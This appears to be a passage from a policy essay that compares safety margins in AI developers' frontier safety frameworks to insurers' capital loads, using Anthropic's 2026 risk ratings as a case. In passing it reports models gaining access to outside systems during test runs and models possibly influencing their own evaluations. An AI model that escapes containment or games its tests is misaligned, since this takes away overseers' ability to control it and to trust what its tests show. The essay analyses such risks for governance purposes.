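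Tests can also fail without any deception. After its models gained access to outside systems, Anthropic reported that its pre-release audits had not revealed misalignment this severe. It has since added tests for the behaviour, including a hacking exercise with a deliberately misconfigured environment and no legitimate solution. These should help catch a repeat, but Anthropic still finds it hard to identify the most worrying behaviour before release.

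If a model can influence its tests, the safety margin shouldn't depend only on the results. Requiring a score twice as good adds little protection if the model can produce any score.

### What could serve as a load in a safety framework

A developer could set its thresholds lower, so that stricter safeguards begin before a model is thought dangerous. Similarly, Anthropic's policy says it may be sensible to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds for automated research, with less demanding safeguards. This gives some protection against underestimating a listed threat. But it has the same weakness as the 20% load, because a lower threshold for biology does little about a route to harm unrelated to biology.

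Developers can also remove such a margin. The Next Web reports that Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons used to cover AI that could "significantly help" threat actors and now covers AI that could "functionally substitute" for scarce experts. According to Anthropic's August report, its models may significantly help the relevant actors but don't meet the new threshold. The new wording may well describe the danger more accurately, but it reduces the margin that a load would add, because it allows a more capable model before the stricter safeguards apply.

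thezvi accepts that developers need to be able to relax their rules when they have good evidence, because otherwise they would never dare to make strict ones. But thezvi wants a much higher bar for such changes, especially when a model is about to reach the threshold. Insurance regulators have a similar reason to set some capital factors themselves. A company that wants to grow shouldn't have complete freedom to decide how much capital it needs.

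Developers could apply wider safety margins to safeguards as well as thresholds. A developer that thinks its monitoring would catch 95% of dangerous actions could plan as though it would catch only 80%. The assumed miss rate would rise from 5% to 20%, so other protections would need to prevent three quarters of the harm from missed actions to bring expected harm back to the original estimate.

General containment is the closest equivalent to capital, because it can limit harm from many causes. A developer might restrict what its agents can reach, require a person to approve irreversible actions, and keep a way to shut everything down. thezvi argues that developers should assume an AI can escape its isolated test environment, and notes that Anthropic mostly does so. If the test environment fails in 1% of cases and a second barrier fails in 10% of those, a model gets past both in 0.1% of cases,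 whatever its objective. The second barrier helps much less if the same misconfiguration disables both.

Containment can't prevent every harm, because a model could give a user dangerous advice without leaving its environment, and many harmful uses would look like ordinary work.

Slower release gives a developer time to find problems while fewer people depend on the model. Anthropic used Model 2 in settings with better controls before using it more widely inside the company. This limits exposure much as an insurer does by capping its line size. thezvi welcomed the precaution but noted that reviews before internal use are much shorter than reviews before public release, even though internal use might be more dangerous.

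A longer trial is more likely to catch rare problems. Anthropic's models had gained access to outside systems about once in every 47,000 test runs. A trial of 50,000 similar runs would have had about a 65% chance of including at least one such incident, and a trial of 150,000 about a 96% chance. Someone would also have had to notice the incident. For a fault that appears once in 10 million runs, even the longer trial would have only about a 1.5% chance of including it.

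In August 2026, OpenAI slowed the release of Astra because it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities, Axios reported. OpenAI rated Astra Critical about two weeks later, which suggests that waiting was justified. But cyberattack was already on OpenAI's list, so the delay allowed for uncertainty about a known threat.

Liability insurance is useful alongside the other measures but a poor substitute for them. It would give developers a financial reason to reduce risk if insurers charged more for weaker safeguards, and it could pay some of the victims. But a policy with a $1 billion limit would cover only 1% of a $100 billion disaster, and an exclusion might mean that it paid nothing.

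Containment and slower release seem the most promising of these options for unlisted threats. Both can work against threats nobody has described, although neither gives a numerical upper bound on total risk.

### Anthropic's move from "very low" to "low"

Anthropic's estimate of misalignment risk rose at least once in 2026 without leaving the "very low" category. In February, Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* put the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 at "very low but not negligible". In April, Anthropic still rated the risk from Mythos Preview very low, though higher than for earlier models. The August report raised the rating to "low".

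Anthropic made the August change because it had become less certain. The Next Web reports that the change was "genuinely contested inside the company", with senior people on both sides.

Anthropic could reasonably conclude that the risk was no longer "very low" even if it still believed that its arguments for that rating were probably right. Suppose "very low" means less than 0.1% a year, and the arguments put the risk at 0.05%. If there is a 5% chance that the arguments are wrong, and the risk in that case is 4%, the overall risk is about 0.25%, which is above the 0.1% limit.

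The rating may have needed no extra allowance. thezvi points out that Anthropic rates the risk from engineered misalignment as low, and total risk can't be smaller than one of its parts, so "low" was already the minimum. thezvi would have been inclined to choose "medium", but notes that nobody has strictly defined the difference between these levels. Without strict definitions, outsiders can't tell how large a load Anthropic added.

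The new rating also doesn't seem to have changed any of Anthropic's decisions. Axios reported that the company was not broadly slowing its development. Anthropic probably didn't withhold Model 2 because of the rating, since it described the model as one of many exploratory versions that it never intends to release. Staff were already using the model heavily internally. Anthropic did improve its tests and training after the cybersecurity incidents, but the incidents were reason enough to do that under any rating.

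The higher rating still had some value, because readers learned from it that Anthropic had become less sure. It may also have influenced decisions that the company hasn't published. Anthropic could also argue that a low risk doesn't justify slowing down, particularly if competitors with weaker safeguards would continue. That position would be coherent, but it would make the new rating more a disclosure of uncertainty than a load.

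An insurer that raises its capital load from $8 million to $20 million has to find another $12 million, sell less cover or buy more reinsurance. The safeguards in Anthropic's policy depend on capability thresholds, so raising a risk estimate from "very low" to "low" doesn't automatically trigger any of them.

Anthropic could attach a consequence to a higher rating fairly easily. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, can require an outside review of a Risk Report, but The Next Web noted in August that the Trust had not done so. Outside reviewers have examined parts of the report anyway. A rule that any increase in a rating triggers a full review, and limits internal use of new models until the reviewers finish, would penalize uncertainty roughly as a capital load does.
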